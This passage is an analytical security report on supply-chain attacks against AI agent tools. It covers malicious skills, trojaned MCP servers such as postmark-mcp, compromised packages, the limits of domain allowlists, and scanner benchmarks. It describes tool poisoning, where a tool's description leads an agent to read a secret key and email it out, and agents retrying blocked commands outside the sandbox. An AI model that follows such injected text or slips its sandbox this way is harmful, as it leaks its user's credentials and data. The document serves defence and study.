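# Supply-chain attacks on AI agent tools, and why allowlists fail to stop data exfiltration

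## How AI agents load tools and what an allowlist checks

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text and outputs a request for an action, then the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call by name to do things such as read a file, query a database or send an email. Third parties write many of these tools, publish them in public catalogues, and keep updating them after users install them.

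A supply-chain attack reaches its victims inside software that they install or update in the ordinary way. Attackers who target an agent usually want data, such as access keys, source code or customer records. Exfiltration means moving data to someone who should not have it. One common defence is a domain allowlist, a list of internet hosts that the agent's programs may contact, with all other hosts blocked. The attack and the defence both depend on how an agent loads a tool.

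Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, in a setup many teams would consider careful. The project folder holds source code and a configuration file containing a secret key to the company's cloud account. The developer has given the agent two extra tools. One sends email through the company's mail provider and runs on the provider's machines. The other strips stray characters from text and fixes the spacing. It runs on the laptop and comes from a public marketplace, and the developer has never met its author. The agent's shell commands can reach only three hosts: the model provider, because some of the project's scripts call its models; a package registry, from which the build downloads code libraries; and a code host, where the team keeps its repository.

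### One tool call from start to finish

Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. The application that runs the agent is the host, and it opens a separate client connection to each server, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lays out. A call then goes like this:

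1. The host asks each server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a plain-language description and a format for the inputs. It can also include a format for the output and "annotations" about how the tool behaves.
2. The host loads the definitions into the model's context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it when it writes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, note that they typically go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types.
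3. The user asks for something. The model picks a tool and writes a request containing the tool's name and the inputs, which in the example might be a messy paragraph for the text-cleaning tool.
4. The host passes the request to the server, perhaps after asking the user for approval. The server's code runs, with whatever permissions that program has.
5. The server returns a result and the host adds it to the context. The model reads it, then either answers the user or asks for another call.

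The model receives the tool's description at step 2, before it calls any tool. Even a tool the model never calls therefore adds its author's text to the model's context, next to the definitions from every other server. Li and colleagues built an attack that uses this, in which the model never calls the malicious tool.

According to the Model Context Protocol page on architecture, servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation", and the full history stays with the host. This limits what a server receives by default. It does much less to limit what a server contributes, because text from all the servers ends up in one context, from which the model generates the next call. If the model copies the secret key into the input of the text-cleaning tool, the text-cleaning server receives the key without any part of the protocol malfunctioning.

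A person could catch that at step 4. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human be able to refuse calls and that the host show the inputs before sending them, but it requires neither. Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each permission prompt the more of them they see. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of these prompts, though most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the number alone doesn't prove carelessness.

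### Who can change a tool after installation

MCP servers are either local or remote. A local server is a program on the user's own machine. The protocol's security guidance warns that such servers run with the same privileges as the client that launched them, and advises starting them in a sandbox, which limits the files and network a program can reach. Without a sandbox, the text-cleaning server can open any file the developer can open, even without a request from the model. A remote server runs on someone else's computers. It cannot open files on the user's machine by itself, and has access only to what the agent sends and any account the user has connected to it.

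Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can find and load as needed. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes the same open format and gives company expense policies as an example of what a skill might contain. A plugin is a larger bundle. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code plugin can add skills, MCP servers, further agents and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Installing a plugin also installs any other plugins it depends on.

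Users get all of these from marketplaces, which have less supervision than the word can suggest. A Claude Code marketplace is a catalogue of plugins, and any GitHub repository or local folder can serve as one. Many local MCP servers are packages from the underlying package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and they install other packages as dependencies.

| What the user adds | Where its code runs | Who can change it later |
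|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | The user's machine | The publisher, through a new version that the user or an updater installs |
| Remote MCP server | The operator's machines | The operator, at any time, with no action by the user |
| Skill | The user's machine, if it includes scripts | The publisher, through an update; also any local program that can write to the folder |
| Plugin | The user's machine, plus any remote servers it connects to | The publisher, automatically if the marketplace has auto-update on |
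| Code package | The user's machine | Its maintainers, and the maintainers of every package it depends on |

Users can prevent a local tool from changing by pinning it, which means fixing it to one exact reviewed version, but they have no comparable control over a remote server. Anthropic points out that a remote server's behaviour can change at any point after approval, so the user's decision at installation may no longer apply. The protocol explicitly allows some of these changes. A server's set of tools may change over time, and the server can notify the client, which then fetches the new definitions.

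Anthropic states that Claude Code's auto-update is on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for community and third-party ones. Plugins from community and third-party marketplaces therefore stay unchanged until the user updates them or turns on auto-update. This default is a compromise, because it also delays security fixes.

### Code and text

Any third-party tool can contain code that does harm when it runs, text that misleads the model that reads it, or both.

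The familiar risk is in the tool's code. A trojaned tool does its advertised job while also doing something harmful. The text-cleaning server could clean every paragraph perfectly and, during the same call, open the configuration file and copy the key. The model has no part in this and receives only the clean text.

The text risk exists because a model takes in the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. When that text is in a tool's description, or in anything else the tool supplies to the model, the attack is called tool poisoning. For example, the text-cleaning tool's description could lead the model to read the key and send it with the email tool. The text-cleaning code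 itself might contain nothing harmful, and the email tool would be working as intended.

Tools that aren't malicious can also deliver injected text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that has passed every malware check but still loads a poisoned README, the introductory file of a code project, directly into the model's context. *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes injected text arriving the same way through web pages, READMEs and bug reports.

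A check for one risk generally misses the other. Anthropic observes that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code address the code but not prompt injection. Reading a tool's description, however carefully, does not show what its program does. The model is also poorly equipped to detect either risk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls a malicious Model Context Protocol (MCP) server "indistinguishable to the agent from a legitimate tool provider". The protocol's annotations do not help much, since the server writes them about its own tools. The MCP specification sensibly requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but clients still need a way to tell which servers to trust.

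Skills are an awkward case, because a user installs a skill precisely so that the model will follow its text.

### One request allowed, one blocked

A sandbox can limit the damage from both risks because it restricts what a program can reach, regardless of why it tries. In Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic documents in detail, the operating system confines the shell commands that the agent runs. By default, these commands can write to the project folder and a temporary directory, and can read nearly everything on the machine, including credential files. They can reach the network only through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that enforces the domain allowlist.

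If the package manager needs a library while the agent builds the project, it requests a connection to the registry through the proxy. If the registry's hostname is on the allowlist, the proxy opens the connection and relays data in both directions. The data is encrypted with TLS, which also protects ordinary web browsing, and by default the proxy does not decrypt it. The proxy can therefore check only the hostname, so it treats a download from a host and an upload to it the same way.

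If a script in the same build tries to send a file to an unapproved host, the proxy finds no match. Depending on the settings, Claude Code then asks the user, leaves the decision to a second model that reviews actions, or refuses. If it refuses, the script gets an error and the file stays on the laptop. This is an improvement over an unrestricted machine, where the transfer would have gone through.

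Claude Code's sandbox, however, is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Local MCP servers, hooks and the built-in web-fetching tool all run outside it. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, partly because some of them need to connect to databases and other programs on the computer.

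In the example, the three-host list restricts neither extra tool. The text-cleaning server can contact any host the laptop can, and the email tool is designed to send text to other people. The developer could tighten the restrictions by running the whole agent, including local servers, inside a container or virtual machine with its own filter, but would then have to add the mail provider to the list as a fourth entry.

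Codex's cloud agent has a stricter default, with no internet access unless the user enables it, but setup scripts, which run before the agent starts, have full access. A user who enables access can choose a preset allowlist of about 70 domains that software projects commonly need, including npm, PyPI and GitHub. The user can also restrict requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information rather than submit it. Claude Code's proxy checks the host but not the method by default.

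### Approved domains, approved tools, approved commands

Vendors and administrators use "allowlist" for at least three different controls. Someone who hears that an agent "has an allowlist" should ask which one.

A list of approved domains checks where a connection goes. OpenAI (2026) has published part of its internal Codex configuration. This configuration allows the company's own domains and a Microsoft login host, blocks Pastebin (where anyone can post text), and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations.

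Before a tool call runs, an allowlist checks which tool the model has requested. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Rules like these identify tools by name, but names don't identify tools reliably. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within a single server, but two servers may both offer a tool named "search", and server names may not be unique either. A more serious problem is that the code or description behind a name can change, so approval of a text-cleaning tool, for example, covers whatever the server currently offers under that name.

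An allowlist checks the text of a shell command against a list of approved commands. OpenAI's rules, for instance, let Codex view and list pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) without asking for approval. This works well for commands that do one small, fixed thing, but badly for a command such as "run the tests", which executes whatever the test files contain at the time. Anthropic explains that Claude Code uses a command's text to decide whether to allow it before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process, even when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

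One allowlist can also weaken another. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, where the domain list doesn't apply. If a rule approves every use of curl, a common program for transferring data, a retried curl command runs without a prompt. Administrators can turn off these retries, and probably should if they rely on the domain list.

People had ordinary reasons to allow the three hosts in the example. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security products, finds that people approve npm so that agents can install packages, and GitHub so that they can fetch code. It adds that anyone with a free account can publish on either site. An attacker can also have an account with the model provider, and a hostname check cannot distinguish that account from the developer's.

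## How malicious tools reach users

The developer in the example installed a text-cleaning tool from a stranger, who could have been an attacker. An attacker can also copy a popular tool, take over the address a catalogue entry points to, publish through a real maintainer's release system, or tamper with the servers that deliver the download. Each of these methods has a documented case, and each requires the attacker to control something different. Advice such as "install only from publishers you know" helps against a new account but not against malware released under the real publisher's name.

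### A new account on an open marketplace

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill there. Koi Security, which sells protection for agents, audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Of those, 335 used the same trick, and Koi named that campaign ClawHavoc.

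The skills posed as plausible tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube summariser, and some had names that were slight misspellings of ClawHub. Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section said users needed another program first. On Windows this program was an archive on GitHub, and on a Mac it was a script that users had to copy from a public text-sharing site and paste into the terminal. The Mac script led, after a few more downloads, to Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

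The skill could therefore contain only directions to the malware. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, this let the attackers change the malware on the text-sharing site without editing the published skill. Accounts differ on who followed the directions. The Hacker News describes a person copying a command, while Unit 42 describes instructions for the agent to run it. Both could have happened, because people and agents read the same file.

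The campaign is well established. OpenSourceMalware, a threat-intelligence site, also flagged it and found that the skills shared one control server, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that ClawHub skills were distributing Atomic Stealer. The figure of 341 comes only from Koi. Unit 42 repeats it, but Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's product, so this is not an independent check.

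OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded with a reporting feature that hides a skill by default once more than three users report it. ClawHub then added automated screening, but Unit 42 still found five downloadable malicious skills between February and May 2026. On 17 May, one account published two skills for users of TradingView, a site for market traders. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and only the server and the stealer were new. ClawHub deleted the five skills and banned the accounts behind them, though under the original rule a banned publisher could have returned with another week-old GitHub account.

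### A copy that turns malicious later

A new account has no reputation, so some attackers build one before they do any harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, an August 2026 article on research by the security firm Zenity Labs, describes a case on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under very similar names. The copies did nothing harmful at first. Once they had a solid number of installations, the attackers changed them to make the agent gather SSH keys (which open remote logins), cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and send them out with details of the machine.

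The delay undermines two common checks. Users who read the skill carefully on the day they install it find only harmless text, and those who rely on popularity see a large number of installations that the skill collected while it was harmless. An unofficial email server called postmark-mcp had turned malicious in much the same way in 2025.

A user who installed a harmless copy of a skill and never updated it should still have that copy. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but this only stops new installations. Anyone else who installed one still has its folder on their machine until they delete it.

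Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, which it believes attackers were holding for later use. This is weaker evidence, since people also reserve names for innocent reasons.

### A repository or a name that changes hands

A catalogue entry often just links to files hosted elsewhere. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two large registries that mostly index skills by crawling public code repositories, with no central vetting. Whoever controls a repository can change the skill, and control can pass to someone else without any visible change in the catalogue. For example, if a developer renames or deletes a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put new files at the old address.

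AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons, calls attacks of this kind SkillJacking. Its September 2026 report *Plugin4Shell*, which is mainly about a way around pinning, summarises the finding that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them. AIR is the only source for this number and sells a remedy, so the number deserves some caution. The mechanism is plausible, though, and in one respect it is worse for users than ClawHavoc, because a careful user could have checked the skill's author and history before installing it and found both to be genuine.

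Trusted programs sometimes recommend tools under names that nobody has registered. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes how code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf recommended extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions. Anyone could have registered one of the missing names, and the editors would have recommended whatever they uploaded. Koi registered the names itself and uploaded harmless placeholders. The placeholder for the PostgreSQL database was installed more than 500 times, even though it had no icon and its description called it a placeholder.

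### A real maintainer's release pipeline

MemTensor develops MemOS, an open-source framework that gives agents memory. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), a report for the security company Socket, identified two compromised MemTensor packages on 23 September 2026. One was an npm plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemTensor's memory service, and the other was MemoryOS, a Python package on PyPI. Both carried a program that steals developers' secrets.

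Many software projects use an automated pipeline to build each release and upload it to a registry with a publish token, a secret that the registry accepts as proof that the upload comes from the project. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the security company SafeDep concluded that the attacker pushed changes to MemTensor's repositories that made the pipeline leak these tokens. A Taiwanese news report, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), adds that the changes came through a maintainer's GitHub account. With the tokens, the attacker could publish under the project's name, so a user who checked the publisher would have seen the correct name.

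The malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. On npm, versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, perhaps because the attacker was testing changes to the program. Socket published its report at 09:16 that morning, within seven hours of the first malicious release, but automatic updaters could have installed a malicious version before then. The malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News wrote about them that day.

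The npm plugin started the program when OpenClaw's gateway started and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. At each recall, it also passed the program the text of the user's prompt. The Python package started the program as soon as an application imported the library. Neither package relied on an installation script, a common trigger for npm malware, so disabling those scripts would not have stopped the program from running.

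The program looked for cloud keys, SSH keys and tokens for GitHub and the package registries, and sent what it found to a domain the attacker controlled. A domain allowlist would have blocked that transfer if it covered the process running the plugin. The program could also spread by publishing itself inside other npm and PyPI packages and GitHub workflows. That traffic would go to GitHub and the registries, which many allowlists approve. 林 reported that, as of 26 September, nobody had seen it spread to other packages.

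### An editor's extension marketplace

A marketplace can also deliver a malicious tool that the named publisher never released. On 29 October 2026, users of the Cursor editor could download a modified copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's extension for using its coding agent in the editor. The name, publisher and bundled program all matched the real product. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that only one file differed, where someone had inserted 66 lines before the genuine code.

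OpenSourceMalware wrote the next day that the malicious version was on Open VSX, from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions, and raised the possibility that an attacker had compromised an Anthropic employee. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, rules this out. Open VSX never held the malware, and the attacker had reached Cursor's own servers in four steps:

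1. Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of past coding-agent sessions. A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials let the attacker into some of Cursor's online business tools, which held more data and more credentials.
4. With a stolen credential, the attacker put modified copies of the extension directly on the cache, the store of copies from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads.

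Cursor has an interest in saying that the trouble "started at Fireworks", but it acknowledges that the incident involved its own data, credentials and systems. If its account is right, users could have protected themselves only by comparing the file they received with Anthropic's own release. Checking the publisher's name, or even inspecting the original on Open VSX, would not have been enough.

*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), an advisory from the security company Phorion, notes that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. The attacker could have used this access more effectively. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October, the code collected details of the machine, including the names of environment variables, where developers often keep secret keys. It then tried to set up permanent remote login, which failed on most machines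 because turning on the login service requires administrator rights that the extension did not have. The code still added the attacker's login key and left scripts that keep running after the user uninstalls the extension.

### How common malicious skills are

All these cases show that the routes work, but they say little about how often a skill is malicious. The most careful estimate comes from Liu and colleagues. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, 25,187 from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, and narrowed them down in three stages:

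1. **Pattern search.** They searched every skill for 14 patterns associated with attacks, such as code that collects access keys or downloads and runs a remote program. A language model also read the written instructions for hidden or manipulative text. This produced 4,287 candidates.
2. **Test runs.** They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake keys as bait, and recorded which files it opened and where it connected. 762 candidates did something suspicious, such as contacting a host that their documentation did not mention.
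3. **Human review.** Two of the researchers examined all 762 independently. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least "probable".

This left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the total. A single actor, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of them. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 problems in the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in the main instruction file, against 8.5% in executable code. This fits ClawHavoc, where the dangerous part was a paragraph of setup instructions.

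The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The paper treats the removals as outside confirmation that the skills were malicious, but they are fairly weak evidence because a registry has little reason to dispute a list of malware from academics.

The study reports its figure as a lower bound. A recheck of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would contain roughly 80 more attacks, raising the share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of those rechecked contained dormant triggers that did not fire during the 60-second test. The study does not count these as malicious, and the number that are is probably the largest uncertainty in the estimate. A snapshot also misses any skill that turns malicious afterwards, like the copies on skills.sh. The study does not cover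 MCP servers, private skills or official collections.

Other published figures are much higher. Unit 42 cites one from Bitdefender, an antivirus company. Liu and colleagues cite two more, one from an earlier academic scan and one from Cisco's Skill Scanner program.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two large indexes, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
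| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Agent skills | Skills the program rated critical | 10.7% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early 2026 | Skills its audit judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Earlier academic scan | Agent skills | Skills with potentially risky patterns | 26.1% |

Part of the gap exists because the Cisco figure and the earlier academic figure count warnings, which many harmless tools trigger. A password manager has to read passwords, and a security tester's toolkit may look like an attack. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the pattern search alone flagged 4.4% of skills, and the later stages confirmed fewer than one in 25 of those. The percentage of skills flagged by a scanner that never runs them is therefore a poor guide to how many are malicious.

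Koi and Bitdefender did try to count malicious skills, but their numbers are higher because they examined a small, new marketplace while one campaign was flooding it. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's rate drops from 11.9% to 0.2% (6 of 2,857 skills). Without the most active actor, the rate found by Liu and colleagues drops from 0.16% to 0.07% (72 skills), so the two rates become much closer. Koi's original figure fairly described what a ClawHub visitor faced that month, but it doesn't apply to agent skills in general.

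These percentages do not measure the chance that a user's next installation is malicious, because people do not pick skills at random and attackers choose names that people are likely to search for.

### Downloads, installations and victims

Reports on these attacks often conflate the numbers of downloads, installations and confirmed victims. A download is one transfer of a file, and one person or automated build can cause many. An installation puts the tool on a machine, although registries count installations differently. A confirmed victim is someone whose machine ran the malicious part and who lost data or control as a result. Each number can be far smaller than the one before.

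The largest figure is for copied skills on skills.sh, where one family was installed more than 1.7 million times. One user can account for several installations, and some presumably came before the attackers added anything harmful. Zenity could not say how many people were victims, although TechRadar's headline uses the word "victims".

AIR says SkillJacking affected 134,000 agents. An agent with one of the 925 skills was exposed once someone else controlled the repository, but it could be harmed only if the new owner changed the skill and the agent loaded the changed version. AIR's separate figure of more than 26,000 agents came from a malicious skill the company planted as a demonstration, so it measures how far such a skill can spread, not how much criminals have stolen. For MemTensor, 林 gives the project's roughly 11,500 GitHub stars, but people can star a project without installing it.

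Cursor's figure is the most useful because it covers particular files over a known period of about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the cached versions of those files. Cursor first described these users as "affected", then wrote more carefully in its November update that they "potentially received" the malicious build. The number is an upper limit on how many people received the extension through this route, and Cursor has not said how many of them lost anything. Cursor advised anyone who installed the extension to replace every credential the machine could reach, because it could not rule out that the attacker had returned through the backdoor to steal them.

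## Tools that steal data in their own code

A trojaned tool, like a text-cleaning server that copies a key while it tidies a paragraph, steals data during a call that looks normal to the model. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a tool by comparing it with a harmless original. The two have the same name, description, and input and output formats, and they return the same output for every input. The only difference is that the trojaned version also performs a hidden action when it runs. Comparing descriptions or outputs therefore cannot reveal the trojan. The evidence is in the code and in the files and network connections it uses.

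### The postmark-mcp email server

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put an MCP server on GitHub that let agents send email through a Postmark account. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists the server's four tools, which sent an email, sent an email from a template, listed the templates and reported delivery statistics. Postmark had never published the server on npm, so anyone could take its name there.

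On 15 September 2025, someone copied the code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. The uploader's account had 31 other packages, and the linked GitHub profile appeared to belong to a real developer. Koi, which discovered the theft, counts fifteen clean versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that blind-copied outgoing emails to the attacker.

The postmark-mcp package became malicious two days after its first release, although Koi warns that a tool like this "can be completely legitimate for months" first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the first malicious version to 17 September. The fifteen clean versions made the package look established, but almost nobody could have had time to test it.

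The theft is well documented. Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, and Postmark confirmed the blind copying. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, records the same finding from Google's open-source security team. In the published code, the added line is in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the tool for sending from a template, so the usual description, "every email", is slightly too broad.

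When the agent sent an email, the server added the extra recipient and passed the message to Postmark's own client library, using the access token for the user's account. Postmark then delivered the email to everyone listed. The information available at each point was very different:

| Who or what | Information available | Sign of the blind copy |
|---|---|---|
| User | The recipient, subject and text, if the host displayed the call, then a report that the email was sent | None |
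| Model | The tool's definition, the call it wrote, and a result with the message ID, recipient and subject | None |
| Tool's code | The whole email, the attacker's address and the Postmark token | The address itself |
| Postmark | The whole email and all its recipients | The address, in the account's email logs |

Asking the user to approve each email would not have helped. An approval prompt shows the inputs the model wrote, and this tool had no input for a blind copy. The tool's code added the blind-copy address after the user would have approved the email.

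A domain allowlist would not have helped either. The server has to contact Postmark to send any email, and the stolen copy left in the same request as the real one. Snyk advised users to block outgoing traffic to the attacker's domain, but this would not have stopped the copies, because the published code never connects to that domain. Postmark's servers delivered them from outside the user's network. Snyk's other advice, to uninstall the package and search the email logs for the attacker's address, was more useful.

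The uploader deleted the package after Koi contacted them, and by 25 September it was gone from npm. Existing installations kept working and copying emails. Semgrep points out that users could have avoided this by running the genuine server from GitHub. Postmark has since released an official package, @activecampaign/postmark-mcp, prefixed with the company's name to make it harder to imitate.

### A model that nobody deceived

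The postmark-mcp tool contained no injected text, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it. The user wanted to send an email, the model called the email tool, and the tool correctly reported that it had sent the email.

Defences that look for suspicious text can also miss malicious code inside a tool. In a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, guard models that check a tool's inputs and outputs missed nearly all the trojaned tools. Snyk recommended its own scanner, mcp-scan, which looks for signs of tool poisoning, but acknowledged that this attack used a backdoor in the code.

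Making a model more resistant to injected text can help indirectly. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a malicious tool's description may contain injected text that makes the agent choose it over other tools. A more resistant model would choose such a tool less often, so the tool's code would run less often. This helps when the malicious tool has to compete with others to be chosen. With postmark-mcp, however, the user had installed the tool to send email, so the agent was correct to choose it.

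### Koi's estimate of 300 organisations

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using postmark-mcp by assuming that "maybe 20%" of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi called this a guess and gave no measurements to support the 20% or the number of emails.

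The figure of "1,500 a week" is also weak evidence of regular use. The Hacker News reports that the package had 1,643 downloads in total, and it was on npm for ten days at most, so the figure covers nearly all its downloads and is not a steady rate. Some of those downloads were of the clean versions, although users who updated later would have received the added line.

Many of the downloads were probably automated. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the count includes downloads by automated builds, mirrors that copy the whole registry, and robots that analyse new packages.

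*Download pumping*, a study by the security company Tenable, measured how many downloads automated systems generate. Tenable published test packages that nobody had a reason to install, then repeatedly released new versions. When it changed only the version number, each release drew about 136 downloads. At that rate, twelve releases would produce roughly 1,630 downloads. postmark-mcp had about eighteen releases in three days, so automated systems could account for all 1,643 of its downloads. This doesn't prove that they did, since Tenable measured other packages at a later date, but the download count isn't evidence that postmark-mcp had 300 users, or even 30.

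Koi identifies no organisation that lost email. It also says that all 1,500 weekly downloads are "still compromised", which contradicts its assumption that only a fifth were in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* nevertheless called the server "popular" and repeated the claim that it was part of hundreds of developers' workflows.

### What a trojaned tool can reach

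A trojaned tool can always steal its inputs, because it needs them to do its job. An email tool receives the recipients, subject and text of each email. The text-cleaning tool in the example receives whatever paragraphs the developer wants cleaned, which could include a contract or a customer's complaint.

Hu and colleagues point out that a tool does not usually receive the user's prompt or the history of earlier calls unless the agent passes them as inputs. The compromised MemTensor plugin did receive prompts, because it searched for memories related to them.

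A local tool outside a sandbox can also read the user's files, including the agent's stored memory and documents, and the environment variables that its process receives. Developers commonly keep access keys in a file named .env, and many legitimate tools read that file when they start. The postmark-mcp server did so to find the user's Postmark token. The published code could easily have sent the token to the attacker but did not, so the attacker stole far less than the tool could access.

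Researchers at the security company Kaspersky built an MCP server that posed as a developer's assistant and connected it to the Cursor editor on a lab computer, according to the company's research site, Securelist. The server's three tools analysed projects, checked configuration files and suggested improvements to the working environment. All three also started the same hidden search for data including .env files, SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The server took up to the first 100 KB of each file it found. It removed the secrets from the results it returned to Cursor, so the tools' advice looked normal.

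A network sensor revealed the server by flagging traffic to a host whose name resembled GitHub's. The captured traffic contained an access key and a database password from the test project. Kaspersky recommends logging every prompt and response. Such a log may expose injected instructions, but in this test it would have shown only sensible requests and answers. A domain allowlist would have worked better here than against postmark-mcp if it had covered the server's process, because nobody had approved the lookalike host.

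### How existing detectors did in MalTool

If the model cannot notice a trojan, a scanner that reads the tool's code might. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a large collection of malicious tools. They first defined 13 harmful behaviours and sorted them by the security property that each one breaks:

| Property | Harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality: keeping data private | Sending the tool's inputs to a remote host; saving them in a local file to collect later; sending local files to a remote host; searching for credentials; using stolen credentials |
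| Integrity: keeping data and code correct | Adding false records to the agent's memory or documents; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an outside program |
| Availability: keeping the system usable | Overloading the main processor; overloading the graphics processor; delaying the tool's response; encrypting files |

The collection has 1,300 tools whose only function is one of these harmful behaviours, and 5,727 trojaned versions of real tools from three public catalogues. The researchers ran 130 of the trojaned tools by hand, and every one did its advertised job while also carrying out the harmful behaviour. For comparison, they kept 4,846 unmodified tools from 1,147 code repositories.

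The researchers tested six detectors. VirusTotal runs a file through many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group, use language models to examine agent tools. The researchers also tested a combined detector, which raised an alarm if any of the six did.

The table shows the trojaned-tool results most directly related to data theft. Its last column pools the study's separate figures for 11 categories of harmless tools.

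| Detector | Missed: sends inputs out | Missed: sends files out | Missed: searches for credentials | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 13% | 5% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 60% | 61% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 49% | 67% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 20% | 90% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66% | 36% | 71% | 36% |
| All six combined | 9% | 8% | 4% | 66% |

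The combined detector missed few trojans, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of these flagged repositories and found nothing explicitly malicious. Hu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 81% for this detector, but flagging everything would have scored 86%, because 86% of the test samples were malicious.

Bandit's low miss rates are misleading for a similar reason. A detector that flags most real tools will also flag most trojans made from them, whether or not it recognises the harmful part. When the harmful code stood alone, Bandit missed 50% of the tools that sent out their inputs and 65% of those that sent out files.

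Cisco's scanner did noticeably better than the study's general conclusion of "limited effectiveness" suggests. It caught at least 80% of the trojans that sent data to a remote host and raised very few false alarms, but it missed nine in ten of those that searched for credentials. This may be because those trojans only found and read a .env file, which legitimate tools routinely do.

Even good results on the data-stealing tools in MalTool may not carry over to a case like postmark-mcp. Those tools opened their own connection to an address that stood in for the attacker's. The only connection postmark-mcp made was the one to Postmark that any working version of the tool has to make, and it stole data by adding one extra recipient to an email.

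## Tools that redirect the agent through text

Text that misleads the model can expose the developer's cloud key even if the text-cleaning tool's own code is harmless. The model requests the harmful action, and the host carries it out using whatever files, accounts and other tools the agent can already access.

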